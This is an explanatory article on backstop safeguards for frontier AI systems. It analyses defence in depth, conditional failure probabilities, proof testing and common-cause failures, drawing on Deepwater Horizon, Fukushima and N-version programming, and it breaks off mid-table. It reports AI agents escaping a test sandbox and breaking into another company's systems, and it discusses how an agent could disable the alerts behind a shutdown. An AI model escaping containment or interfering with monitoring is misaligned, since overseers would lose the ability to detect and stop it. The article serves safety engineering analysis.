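# Backstop safeguards for frontier AI and how much protection they add

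## What is a backstop, and where does it sit among the safeguards of a frontier AI system?

In AI safety, a backstop is a safeguard of last resort. It acts only after the primary safeguard, the measure that should normally prevent a given harm, has failed. An automatic shutdown triggered when an AI system leaves its isolated test environment would be a backstop. So would a government order to switch a model off.

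The idea has gained attention because of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models answer questions and also work as agents, running commands, editing files and using other software over long tasks with little supervision.

Safeguards on these models address two dangers. One is misuse, in which a person asks a model for help with something harmful, such as building a weapon or attacking a computer network. The other is misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its instructions or pursues a goal nobody gave it. A serious case of misalignment occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road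 ahead*, 2026). A safeguard can protect well against misuse but poorly against misalignment, so anyone making a claim about a safeguard has to specify which danger they mean.

### The layers around a frontier model

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, reports that its members typically use several safeguards as complementary layers. Engineers call this defence in depth. Because the layers protect against the same harm, the failure of one does not by itself allow that harm. This section describes the layers in use or in preparation in late 2026, in the order a danger meets them.

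The first safeguard against a harmful request is the model's own training. Developers show the model examples of requests it should decline, then reward it for answers preferred by people or by another AI system working from written principles. One of the Forum's examples pairs a request for bomb-making instructions with a refusal. This training changes how the model behaves but doesn't remove its capabilities, which is one reason developers add other safeguards.

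The next safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that read the user's messages and the model's replies and estimate whether either breaks the developer's rules. The Forum cites Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which learn from a written list of permitted and restricted content. This type of classifier can check an answer as the model writes it and stop it before it is finished.

An agent's actions matter more than the text of its answers, so developers also monitor what it does. They can inspect the agent's commands and its chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For its Astra-class models, the requirement also covers all other tool use.

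Containment limits what an agent can reach, even if nobody notices what it is doing. It usually takes the form of a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with restricted access to networks and files. OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes for code that its models write, along with network controls meant to prevent one compromised service from opening a route to the internet on its own. Containment also includes permissions. The Forum mentions human approval before a model runs code and time limits on autonomous work, and argues that such limits keep the possible harm small "even if other safeguards fail".

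A monitor's alert has no effect until somebody acts on it. OpenAI's monitoring system pages researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing when in doubt is a sensible default, but half an hour is a long time for software that runs continuously, and OpenAI itself writes that safeguards have to operate at the speed of the agents.

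Automatic shutdown would remove that delay. OpenAI describes "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as an end goal, so it did not yet have them in August 2026. Powerful systems also run across many computers, as Axios noted in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), so there is no single switch to pull. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, has developed a narrower product called "Agent Kill Switch". It lets an operator halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials that the agent needs.

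Outside the company, a government could order a developer to stop. The Forum's report covers the step before such an order, when developers can escalate severe cases to law enforcement and set internal thresholds for taking a concern to government agencies. These channels inform a government but do not give it a way to shut a system down.

None of the technical layers stops every attack. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. The publication updates an expert review for which more than 30 governments and international bodies provide advisers.

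### Three tests for a backstop

A safeguard that sits late in this sequence is not automatically a backstop. It has to meet three tests:

- It acts only after the primary safeguard has failed.
- It can stop the harm by itself.
- Nothing further stands behind it.

Four measures that people might describe as a last line of defence give quite different results.

| Measure | Acts only after a failure? | Can stop the harm by itself? | Nothing further behind it? |
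|---|---|---|---|
| Second classifier, always running | No | Yes, if the harm lies in the answer | No |
| Shutdown triggered by an alert | Yes | Yes, if it is fast and complete | Yes, within the company |
| Promise to pause training | Yes | Only if the harm comes from the training | No |
| Liability insurance | Yes | No | Often |

The second classifier is better regarded as part of the primary safeguard, together with the first, than as a backstop. Although it arguably deals only with what the first lets through, it screens every message in ordinary traffic, whether or not the first has missed anything, and the developer counts on it when deciding how much protection users normally get. Monitors and staff also provide safeguards behind both classifiers. This doesn't make the second classifier less valuable than a backstop, and it may well prevent more harm over a year.

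A shutdown triggered by an alert comes closest to the definition, but it must meet certain conditions. The alert is part of the backstop because the shutdown never starts if the monitor misses the event. The shutdown must also reach every machine running the system, and it must happen before the damage is done, since switching off an agent does not bring back data it has already copied elsewhere. A developer's shutdown cannot meet these conditions for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that developers cannot recall weights after release.

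After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. Such a pause can end a danger that arises during training, such as an agent attacking other computers. It doesn't affect a model customers are already using, though the developer can still withdraw that model. A promise to pause also protects people only if someone keeps it when doing so is expensive. OpenAI said its own measures involved "significant cost and delays to frontier research". A backstop is credible if it can work and its holder will use it despite the cost and delay.

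Liability insurance pays people after they have suffered a loss. Bengio and colleagues list it among the measures that help a society adapt to shocks, because it reallocates risk and rewards long-term investment in safety. They list automated system shutdown among the measures that absorb a shock while it is happening. An insurer may demand better safeguards before it sells a policy, which gives the developer a reason to install them, but the safeguards provide the protection.

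The same measure can be a backstop for one party and a primary safeguard for another. For a developer, shutting down a runaway agent is the last safeguard. For a government that can order a shutdown, the order is the backstop, and the company's internal measures, including its own shutdown, are all part of the primary safeguard. In July, Hugging Face's access controls were its primary safeguard against intruders, but for OpenAI they were among the safeguards that remained after containment had failed.

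A safeguard's role can also change within one company. In an ordinary product, containment backs up refusal training and classifiers. In the July test, OpenAI had deliberately reduced those other protections to measure what its models could do, so the sandbox became the primary safeguard. Saying that a system "has a backstop" therefore means very little unless it is clear which harm the backstop guards against, and for whom.

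### Where defence in depth comes from

Nuclear engineers developed the layered approach long before AI developers adopted it. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10, 1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, traces its history. Engineers began by placing several physical barriers between radioactive material and the environment. They then added three levels of protection for the barriers: cautious design, control of the plant in operation, and safety systems for accidents. After studying severe accidents, including the partial core melt at Three Mile Island in 1979, they added plans for managing such accidents and for emergencies outside the plant. *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (Yllera, 2017) dates the five-level version to 1988.

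The table lists the five levels of INSAG-10. The right-hand column is a loose comparison with frontier AI and is not part of the nuclear scheme.

| Level | Objective | Essential means | Rough counterpart in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design, high quality in construction and operation | Training to refuse |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems, surveillance | Classifiers and monitoring of actions |
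| 3 | Control accidents that the design foresaw | Engineered safety features and accident procedures | Containment |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Complementary measures and accident management | Staff response and shutdown |
| 5 | Reduce the radiological consequences of a large release | Emergency response outside the plant | Government and public emergency response |

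If one level fails, the next comes into play. Being last is not enough to make a measure a backstop, as the bottom row shows. Emergency services can move people away from a radioactive release but cannot stop it, so they count as a backstop if the harm in question is people's exposure, but not if it is the release itself.

Three of the IAEA group's principles bear directly on AI. The first is that prevention takes priority, because a plant generally performs worse once it has left its normal state, which makes measures to limit an accident less effective and less predictable than measures to avoid one. A backstop for an AI system has the same handicap, since it has to work when the system is already doing something its developer did not expect. The second is that independence between the levels of protection is key, so that a failure at one level does not spread to the next. The third is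 that having several safeguards does not justify running a plant without one of them. In a 2024 report, the group still described defence in depth as fundamental to nuclear safety.

The most familiar picture of the idea comes from the psychologist James Reason. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005) describes each barrier between a hazard and its victims as a slice of cheese with holes that open and close at random. Harm follows when all the holes happen to line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* divides the holes into active failures, which are the errors and violations of front-line workers, and latent failures, such as poor management decisions or flawed design. Latent failures can exist in an organisation well before anything goes wrong.

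*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recounts how an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One of them began its detonation process. Of its four safety mechanisms, the fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, and only the last, a simple low-voltage switch, held. The case supports the argument for a last safeguard. It also fits badly with the Swiss cheese model, in which holes line up by chance, because one accident defeated three of the mechanisms.

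AI researchers have since adopted the term and the picture. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues drew AI safeguards as four slices (training, deployment, monitoring after deployment, and societal resilience) and wrote that layering flawed techniques "can offer much stronger protection against risks". They were more guarded in the full edition of February 2026, where they treated safer models as a first line of defence and monitoring and control during use as a second. They concluded that defence in depth "may be needed" to prevent certain harmful outcomes, because each safeguard has its limits. They also found that evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about them. Societal resilience, which they present as a further layer, is uneven and largely untested.

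The case for more layers is broadly accepted, but the value of any particular layer is mostly unmeasured. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." This gap is especially awkward for a backstop, because its value depends on how it performs on the rare occasions when the primary safeguard has already failed. Shutdown and pause by the developer raise a further difficulty, because the developer's own primary safeguards have just failed and it would lose out by stopping. These problems raise the questions of how much protection a backstop adds and whether its holder must be independent of the party it backs up.

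## How much protection does a backstop add?

The value of a backstop depends entirely on how it performs on demands, the occasions on which the primary safeguard has failed. If harm occurs only when both safeguards fail, its probability is a product:

P(harm) = P(primary fails) × P(backstop fails | primary fails)

The vertical bar means "given that". The second factor is the backstop's conditional failure probability, the chance that it fails when the primary safeguard has failed. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds whether or not the two safeguards are independent.

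### A worked example

Suppose a frontier model faces 1,000 dangerous attempts in a year, and its primary safeguard fails in 1% of them. The backstop then faces 10 attempts a year, and its probability of failing when the primary safeguard has already failed determines how many of them end in harm.

| Conditional failure probability | Harms prevented | Harms left | Chance of at least one harm in the year |
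|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | Over 99.99% |

These are yearly averages, and the last column assumes that the outcome of one attempt does not affect the next. Cutting ten harms a year to one is a great improvement if each is something like a leaked password. But if each is a catastrophe, a backstop that works nine times out of ten still leaves a 63% chance of at least one within a year, so the primary safeguard would have to be far more than 99% effective.

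Halving either probability in the formula halves the expected harm. But the number of harms a backstop prevents depends on how often the primary safeguard fails. If the primary safeguard failed in only 0.1% of attempts, there would be one demand a year, and a backstop with a conditional failure probability of 0.1 would prevent 0.9 harms instead of 9.

A common mistake is to use the backstop's failure rate in isolation in the formula, instead of its failure rate when the primary safeguard has already failed. Suppose an automatic shutdown works in 99 out of 100 drills and faces ten demands a year. Using the drill failure rate gives an estimate of 0.1 harms a year. But if half of the primary safeguard's failures are intrusions that also cut off the alerts that trigger the shutdown, the shutdown fails in all of those cases and in 1% of the others. Its conditional failure probability is then 0.5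 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505, which leaves about five harms a year, fifty times the estimate from the drills. The drills were a valid test of the shutdown mechanism, but they took place under easier conditions than the real demands.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the protection from additional safeguards can vary. They imagine ten AI safety techniques, each with a 0.1 probability of failure. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, that probability is 0.1, the same as with a single technique, so the other nine add no protection.

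A safeguard's conditional failure probability can also vary by danger. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an illustrative calculation in which a classifier that checks incoming requests stops 70% of one type of attack that has got past the model's training, but only 5% of another type, whose harmful content it mostly cannot detect. An average of the two rates would overstate the protection for anyone who mainly faced the second type.

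### Detection, decision and effect

Splitting the backstop's job into three steps makes the conditional failure probability easier to estimate. Something has to detect that the primary safeguard has failed. A person or program then has to decide, in time, to act. The action then has to take effect and stop the harm.

Suppose detection succeeds in 90% of demands, a timely decision to act follows in 80% of detected cases, and the action works in 90% of the cases where that decision is made. The backstop then works in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 64.8% of demands, so it fails more than a third of the time even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the time. With ten demands a year, about 3.5 harms remain.

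A chain like this is at most as reliable as its weakest step. Raising detection from 90% to 99% would cut the remaining harms from 3.5 to 2.9, while raising the share of timely decisions from 80% to 95% would cut them to 2.3. A developer whose staff hesitate to act on alerts would therefore reduce harm more by getting them to act sooner than by further improving its monitors.

All three links must also be completed before the harm occurs, so time spent on detection leaves less for the decision. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts may be fast enough for an agent that is slowly exploring a network. But if an agent can copy data out in five minutes, the backstop would fail even if every employee followed the rule.

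Other industries divide the task similarly. A US Department of Energy document on safety systems cites a 1996 standard that describes such a system as sensors, logic solvers and final control elements that together bring a process to a safe state. On an oil rig, the sensor may be a worker watching a pressure gauge. In an AI company, the corresponding parts are the monitor, the person or program that judges its alert, and whatever stops the model from running.

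### How the chemical industry credits a safeguard

Chemical companies have a standard method for deciding how much protection a safeguard adds, called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?* (2010), a paper for a process safety congress, describes LOPA as a simplified way to check whether a process has enough independent safeguards against a particular accident.

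The analyst takes one accident scenario, estimates how often the event that starts it will occur, and multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, the chance that the safeguard does not work when needed. According to *Layers of Protection Analysis*, a page by the safety consultancy Primatech, the analyst then compares the result with the level of risk the company will tolerate, and if the result is higher, the risk must be reduced further.

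A safeguard has to earn its place in this multiplication. GE's *Safeguards and IPLs*, a guide to the company's risk software, gives a default checklist for an independent protection layer, which includes these conditions:

- The safeguard is independent of the event that starts the accident, so that event cannot also disable the safeguard.
- People can test and verify it by an industry standard.
- It is specific, meaning that it detects a potential hazard and acts to prevent it.
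- It is capable and available at least 90% of the time.

To receive credit, a safeguard must work at least 90% of the time. It then fails at most one in ten times it is needed, so analysts usually divide the frequency of the accident by ten. GE's *LOPA Workflow* summarises the requirements of IEC 61511, an international standard, as independence, specificity, dependability and auditability.

Larger credits require a safety system designed to a particular safety integrity level. The standard cited by the Department of Energy has three levels, each about ten times as reliable as the one before.

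| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Suppose a cooling failure happens once every five years, or 0.2 times a year, and would cause an explosion if nothing stopped it. Two ordinary protection layers, each cutting the risk by a factor of ten, reduce the expected frequency of an explosion to 0.002 a year. If the company tolerates no more than one explosion in 100,000 years, the remaining risk is 200 times too high. The company needs another safeguard with a probability of failure on demand of 0.005 or less, which means a system rated at least safety integrity level 2.

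Multiplying separate failure probabilities gives the right answer only if the safeguards are independent, meaning that each is as likely to fail after the others have failed as it is on its own. Analysts using LOPA must therefore establish independence before they use a safeguard's standalone failure rate, and the factor of ten isn't justified without that check.

This standard is hard for an AI backstop to meet. The shutdown in the example above, which worked in 64.8% of demands, would prevent most of the harm that reached it but would earn no credit under the 90% rule. A real shutdown might also fail the independence requirement if the monitor ran on the same computers as the agent and the agent could interfere with both. Nobody has published a set of demands large enough to show that a developer's shutdown meets the 90% condition, so assigning it a factor of ten would be a guess.

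Primatech warns against a "rush to judgment" and advises companies to spend more time than they usually do deciding whether each candidate layer deserves credit. It also describes management of change, a formal review of any change to a safeguard or another part of the process before the change takes effect. This would be hard to follow in AI development, where companies replace models and the software around them every few months. Testing the shutdown on the old system does not show that it will work on the new one.

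### Why a rarely used safeguard needs testing

A backstop may sit unused for years, unlike a car's brakes, whose faults mostly show up in daily driving. A broken wire or an expired password can therefore go unnoticed until someone needs the backstop. Engineers look for these hidden faults with proof tests, in which they operate the safeguard on a schedule and repair it if it does not work.

The benefit of testing is easy to calculate. Suppose a device breaks down at a constant rate, λ, and staff test it at intervals of length T. If T is short compared with the device's expected life, the chance of a breakdown between two tests is about λT. A breakdown is equally likely at any point in the interval, so on average the device is out of order for half of it before the next test reveals the fault. The average fraction of time for which the device is unavailable is therefore:

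Average unavailability ≈ λT / 2

Halving the interval between tests halves the unavailability, with no change to the device. Figures for blowout preventers, the large valve assemblies that seal an oil well in an emergency, follow this formula. Midé Technology Corporation's *Deep Water Drilling Risk Reduction Assessment* (2010), written for the US offshore regulator, reproduces these figures from an earlier study. The mean time to failure in the table is 1/λ.

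| Fault | Mean time to failure | Test interval | Average unavailability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preventer in the assembly fails to close | 16,193 days | 14 days | 0.04% |
| Control system loses all functions | 4,009 days | 7 days | 0.09% |
| Connector to the upper section fails to unlock | 8,018 days | 190 days | 1.18% |

The connector breaks down half as often as the control system, but it is unavailable for about 14 times as much time in total because staff test it every six months instead of every week.

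Availability falls sharply without tests. If a control system with the same failure rate went untested for nine years, there would be a 56% chance that it was broken at the end, whereas weekly tests would have kept it 99.9% available. The 56% comes from the exact calculation, because the simple formula does not apply over such a long period.

Tests do find many faults. World Oil (2019) cites industry data showing that operators reported 2,040 problems with well-control equipment in 2017. They found 1,475 of these, or 72%, while the blowout preventer was out of service for inspection, maintenance or testing, so staff could repair them before the equipment went back into use.

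A test protects only against the faults it can reveal. If a weekly test covers the control panel but not the emergency battery, the battery's faults build up as if it were never tested. For an AI shutdown, pressing the stop button on an idle system would test very little. A better test would plant a harmless event that the monitor should catch, let the alert travel through the normal channels, and check whether every copy of the system stops in time.

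### What happened when wells needed their blowout preventers

Real demands are the best evidence of a backstop's conditional failure probability, but they are rare by design. To show with 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.1, an operator would need 29 demands in a row without a failure. At ten demands a year, that takes about three years, and few frontier AI systems will stay in use unchanged for that long. Showing that the probability is below 0.01 would take 299 consecutive failure-free demands, or about 30 years.

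Offshore drilling has at least a small record of how well backstops work. The primary safeguards are barriers inside the well, such as heavy drilling fluid and cement, which hold back the oil and gas. If these barriers fail, the crew can close the blowout preventer on the seabed. Its final component is the blind shear ram, a pair of steel blades that cuts through the drill pipe and seals the well. *Blowout Preventer System* (National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, 2012) describes the ram as a device of last resort.

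In March 2010, the risk consultancy Det Norske Veritas (DNV) completed a study of drilling risks for an oil company planning wells in the Beaufort Sea. DNV identified 11 deep-water blowouts between 1980 and 2007. The blowout preventer closed and secured the well in six of them and failed in five, a failure rate of 45% once a blowout had occurred. In the same study, DNV put the reliability of a preventer with a single blind shear ram at 99%.

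The two figures measure different things. According to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, DNV based the 99% on the hours a preventer was out of order as a share of the hours it was installed, so the figure is roughly the chance that a preventer is working on an ordinary day. In a blowout, by contrast, the pressure is extreme, the pipe may have moved, and some of the equipment may already have burned. The academies also point out that a conventional shear ram can almost never cut the thick joints between sections of pipe, which make up 5 to 8% of the pipe's length, and that DNV apparently did not allow for this.

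Eleven cases are too few for a precise estimate. The observed 45% failure rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 77%, at 95% confidence. There are also reasons to think the observed rate could be biased in either direction.

The 45% failure rate may be too pessimistic because it comes from a list of blowouts. A crew can often keep an unwanted flow into a well, known as a kick, from becoming a blowout by closing the preventer early, and the list leaves out those successes. The academies cite a survey of 83 deep-water wells that recorded 48 kicks, far more than the blowouts one would expect from so few wells. The failure rate per kick is therefore probably well below 45%.

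The count of successes, however, looks too high. Midé Technology Corporation reviewed the same database and found ten comparable incidents, including five in which it recorded that the preventer had not failed. According to its notes, the crew used the preventer to close the well in only one of those five. In two others the crew did not use it, in one it had reportedly been removed, and in one the crew diverted the flow instead. The preventer gave no protection in those four incidents, even though it had not malfunctioned. Midé still adopted DNV's figures because it thought DNV might understand the incidents better.

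The notes on the failures fit the chain of detection, decision and effect. In February 1984, off eastern Canada, the ram lacked the power to cut the pipe, and an acoustic backup also failed. That September, an explosion in the Gulf of Mexico severed the hydraulic lines before the crew could close the ram. In 1996 the rams closed but the flow did not change. In 1997 the preventer closed, but too late, because gas had already risen past it.

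Other measurements also support a figure closer to the record of real emergencies than to 99%. In 2002, West Engineering Services, a contractor for the US regulator, examined shear tests on seven preventers. Five of them cut the pipe in the workshop. When the engineers allowed for pressure at the seabed, only three of six passed. This still left out much of what happens in a blowout, when well pressure pushes up against the rams and the pipe may be bent or squeezed.

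The reliability estimates for the backups were largely guesswork. DNV had assumed that an acoustic control system would work 75% of the time. Midé searched the literature and found nothing to support or contradict that number. It lowered the estimate to 25% because layers of water at different temperatures and the scattering of sound would weaken the signal. The regulator was choosing among safeguards partly based on untested judgements.

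### Latent faults at Deepwater Horizon

A month after DNV completed its study, a blowout destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion on 20 April 2010 killed 11 workers and began the largest offshore oil spill in US history. The blowout preventer on the seabed did not seal the well although, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *When All Hell Breaks Loose*, it had six redundant ways to activate a key component.

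Before any equipment failed, the crew misread a pressure test as showing that the cement at the bottom of the well had sealed it, and then missed several signs that oil and gas were flowing in. One sign was that more fluid was coming out of the well than going in. By the time they reacted, oil and gas had passed the blowout preventer on their way up to the rig.

The decision to use the emergency system also came late. The system would close the shear ram and disconnect the rig from the well, but somebody had to start it. The academies found confusion on the bridge over who was in command, and the senior officers didn't decide to use the system until about seven minutes after the first explosion, by which time a supervisor had already tried to start it.

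The rig also had an automatic backup. If an accident cut off power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig, a "deadman" system on the seabed would close the shear ram without anyone having to decide to. The system had two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, so that either could close the ram if the other broke down. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) reports that both pods had wiring faults.

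In the blue pod, the faulty wiring had drained a battery, and the pod did not work. In the yellow pod, the fault made a valve's two electrical coils oppose each other instead of pulling together, so the valve would have stayed shut if both coils had power. But a second drained battery had probably disabled one coil, which happened to cancel out the wiring fault. The other coil then opened the valve, so the deadman system worked that night and the shear ram began to close.

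The ram still could not seal the well. The drill pipe had buckled and lay off-centre between the blades, which stopped them from closing fully. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that the pipe probably buckled because of a large pressure difference between its inside and outside, which arose when the crew closed other parts of the preventer. If so, the crew's reasonable attempt to control the well helped cause the final safeguard to fail.

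Regular tests had not revealed the wiring faults. BP, which owned the well, and Transocean, which owned the rig, routinely inspected the preventer and ran weekly tests of the parts needed for daily drilling. Those tests did not adequately check the emergency systems, and neither industry guidance nor US regulations required a test of the deadman system. The wiring could not have passed the manufacturer's acceptance tests. The manufacturer offered equipment for monitoring the batteries from the rig, but Deepwater Horizon did not have it.

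For most of the ram's time on this well, the companies were relying on a backstop that would have had little chance of working in an emergency, even with perfect wiring. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that, by the manufacturer's published figures, the ram could not reliably cut drill pipe of the diameter the crew had used in every drilling operation before 20 April.

All six means of activation led to a single shear ram. A 2002 risk assessment of this preventer's controls by EQE International, which the academies cite, attributed 56% of the likelihood of a failed emergency disconnection to one valve that fed the ram. Adding ways to trigger a device makes it more likely to start, but doesn't help if the device then fails. In the three-link example above, the backstop would work in only 81% of demands even if the decision link were perfect.

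The academies' committee recommended that regulators require impartial tests of preventers under the most demanding conditions an emergency would bring. Earlier tests of the rams took place on the surface, with the pipe held straight and under tension. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it tested its shutdown only on a cooperative model during normal operations.

### A backstop that works in the air

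The US Air Force's F-16 fighter has a backstop with a much better reputation. Pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they have lost consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or focused too closely on a target. The automatic ground collision avoidance system, in service since 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb and then returns control.

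Its designers worked to three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. Avoiding the collision is the system's purpose, but it comes last because pilots of combat aircraft often fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept taking the controls when there was no danger. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment when it can still recover the aircraft. By the early 2020s, the Air Force had credited it with saving at least ten aircraft.

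That count shows that the system can work, but calculating its conditional failure probability would also require the number of crashes it should have prevented but didn't. The successes are still more informative than a workshop test because each came from a real emergency in which the pilot, the primary safeguard, had failed to react.

The F-16's system has an easier problem at every step than Deepwater Horizon's deadman system, which was also automatic and did start. It detects danger from the aircraft's position, speed and a map, so it doesn't depend on the alertness of the pilot it backs up. It decides when to act by calculating how much time is left. It acts while the aircraft can still fly normally, and it uses the ordinary flight controls. The pilot uses these throughout every flight, so a fault in them is likely to appear long before an emergency. Deepwater Horizon's shear ram had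 to make a cut that it almost never made in service, after the accident had bent the pipe.

An AI shutdown could share some of these advantages. A developer can routinely stop and restart its systems, which would exercise the mechanism as ordinary flying exercises an aircraft's controls. Detection is harder to copy, because the ground is fixed and mapped, so a short calculation can predict a collision with it. A developer has no equivalent map of the harmful things an agent might do, and an agent's first few steps towards an attack can look much like legitimate work.

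## Why do safeguards that look separate fail together?

Two safeguards can use separate equipment or come from separate teams and still fail together. When a single cause makes both fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. This is a particular problem for a backstop, because whatever defeated the primary safeguard may also have disabled the backstop.

### The generators at Fukushima Daiichi

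Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. At Japan's six-reactor Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, the cooling systems mainly ran on electricity or depended on it for control. The grid normally supplied that electricity, with 13 emergency diesel generators as backup. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) describes how the plant lost both on 11 March 2011.

At 14:46 an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 damaged power lines and electrical equipment, and all six units lost their grid supply. One generator was out of service for maintenance. The other 12 started automatically and restored power, as designed. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami wave with a run-up height of 14 to 15 metres came over sea walls designed for 5.5 metres. Only one of the 12 generators, at Unit 6, kept supplying power.

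Units 1 to 5 lost all AC power. The plant's designers had planned for such a blackout to last eight hours, but it lasted more than nine days at Units 1 and 2 and more than 14 days at Units 3 and 4. The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 overheated and melted.

If an analyst had assumed that each of the 12 generators had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the estimated chance of losing at least 11 would have been about one in a billion trillion. That estimate is meaningless because a single wave can reach nearly all of them.

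The water disabled the generators in several ways. It wrecked the shoreline seawater pumps that most of the generators needed for cooling. It also flooded the lower floors of buildings that housed generators and their switchgear, the equipment that connects them to the rest of the plant.

Three of the plant's 13 generators were cooled by air, so they didn't share the others' dependence on seawater pumps. Two of these still shared a vulnerability to flooding. They stood on the ground floor of a building near Unit 4 and appeared to be undamaged, but the flood ruined their switchgear in the basement. The third stood in a separate building on higher ground and kept running.

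The earthquake cut the power, which made the backstop generators necessary, and also caused the tsunami that flooded them. Routine test starts could have given an accurate failure rate for the generators during an ordinary power cut, but that rate would not have applied to a power cut followed by a flood.

An IAEA team visited Japan that spring and concluded that the plant's defence in depth against tsunamis had been insufficient. Its report, *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* (2011), points out that equipment in a flood generally fails suddenly, when the water reaches it. A slightly higher wave can therefore disable everything on one level at once. The team recommended redundancy (having more than one of something), physical separation (keeping them in different places) and diversity (using equipment that works in different ways, so that one cause is less likely to stop it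 all).

### Putting a number on shared failures

Engineers can allow for common causes with the beta-factor model. Suppose two safeguards each fail with probability p, and a share β of those failures comes from causes that disable both. The probability that both fail is then about:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers the shared causes. The second covers the remaining failures, which the model treats as independent, so their probability is multiplied by itself.

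If each safeguard fails 1% of the time and a tenth of the failures are shared, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081. Both safeguards fail together in about 0.108% of cases, about eleven times the 0.01% for independent safeguards. Nearly all of these joint failures come from the shared causes. The table shows other values of β, with p at 1%.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both fail | Compared with independent safeguards | Conditional failure probability of the backstop |
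|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | Same | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 2 times | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.108% | 11 times | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.503% | 50 times | 50% |
| 1 | 1% | 100 times | 100% |

The backstop's conditional failure probability is never lower than β. If a developer made both safeguards ten times as reliable but left β at 0.1, the backstop would still fail about 10% of the times it was needed. A company using layer of protection analysis could not credit it with even the standard tenfold risk reduction, although on its own it would fail only once in a thousand times.

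In the same model, starting from β = 0.1, adding a third safeguard exposed to the same common causes would reduce the chance of total failure only from 0.108% to 0.100%. Halving β with the original two safeguards would reduce it to 0.059%. At Fukushima, another generator in a flooded basement would have added no protection, but placing the switchgear of the two air-cooled generators above the water might have kept both usable.

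β is hard to estimate. An engineer can estimate it from a long record of failures with known causes, but a record that happens to contain no great tsunami will give a figure far too low. The model also doesn't explain why failures are shared. When physical equipment fails together, the reason is often a shared location or supply, but safeguards that share neither can also fail together.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

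Software provides the best evidence of this. A program fails because of mistakes in its design or code rather than wear, and an identical copy contains the same mistakes. Engineers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which several people or teams each write their own program for the same task and the computer uses the majority answer. The proposal depended on separate programmers making different mistakes, so that their programs would fail independently.

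In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile defence system. Each program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before entering the experiment.

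Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random test cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, gave correct results in more than 99.9% of the tests.

Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 of the tests, about ten times as many as the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. The paper does not report that expected number, which is calculated here from its statistics. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

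The table uses their data to show how three of the Irvine programs would have performed as backstops if the primary safeguard had been program 8, from Virginia, which failed 323 times.

| Program used as the backstop | Its own failures in a million tests | Failures at the same time as program 8 | Share of program 8's failures it would have covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 20 | 936 | 323 | 0% |
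| Program 14 | 1,368 | 26 | 92% |
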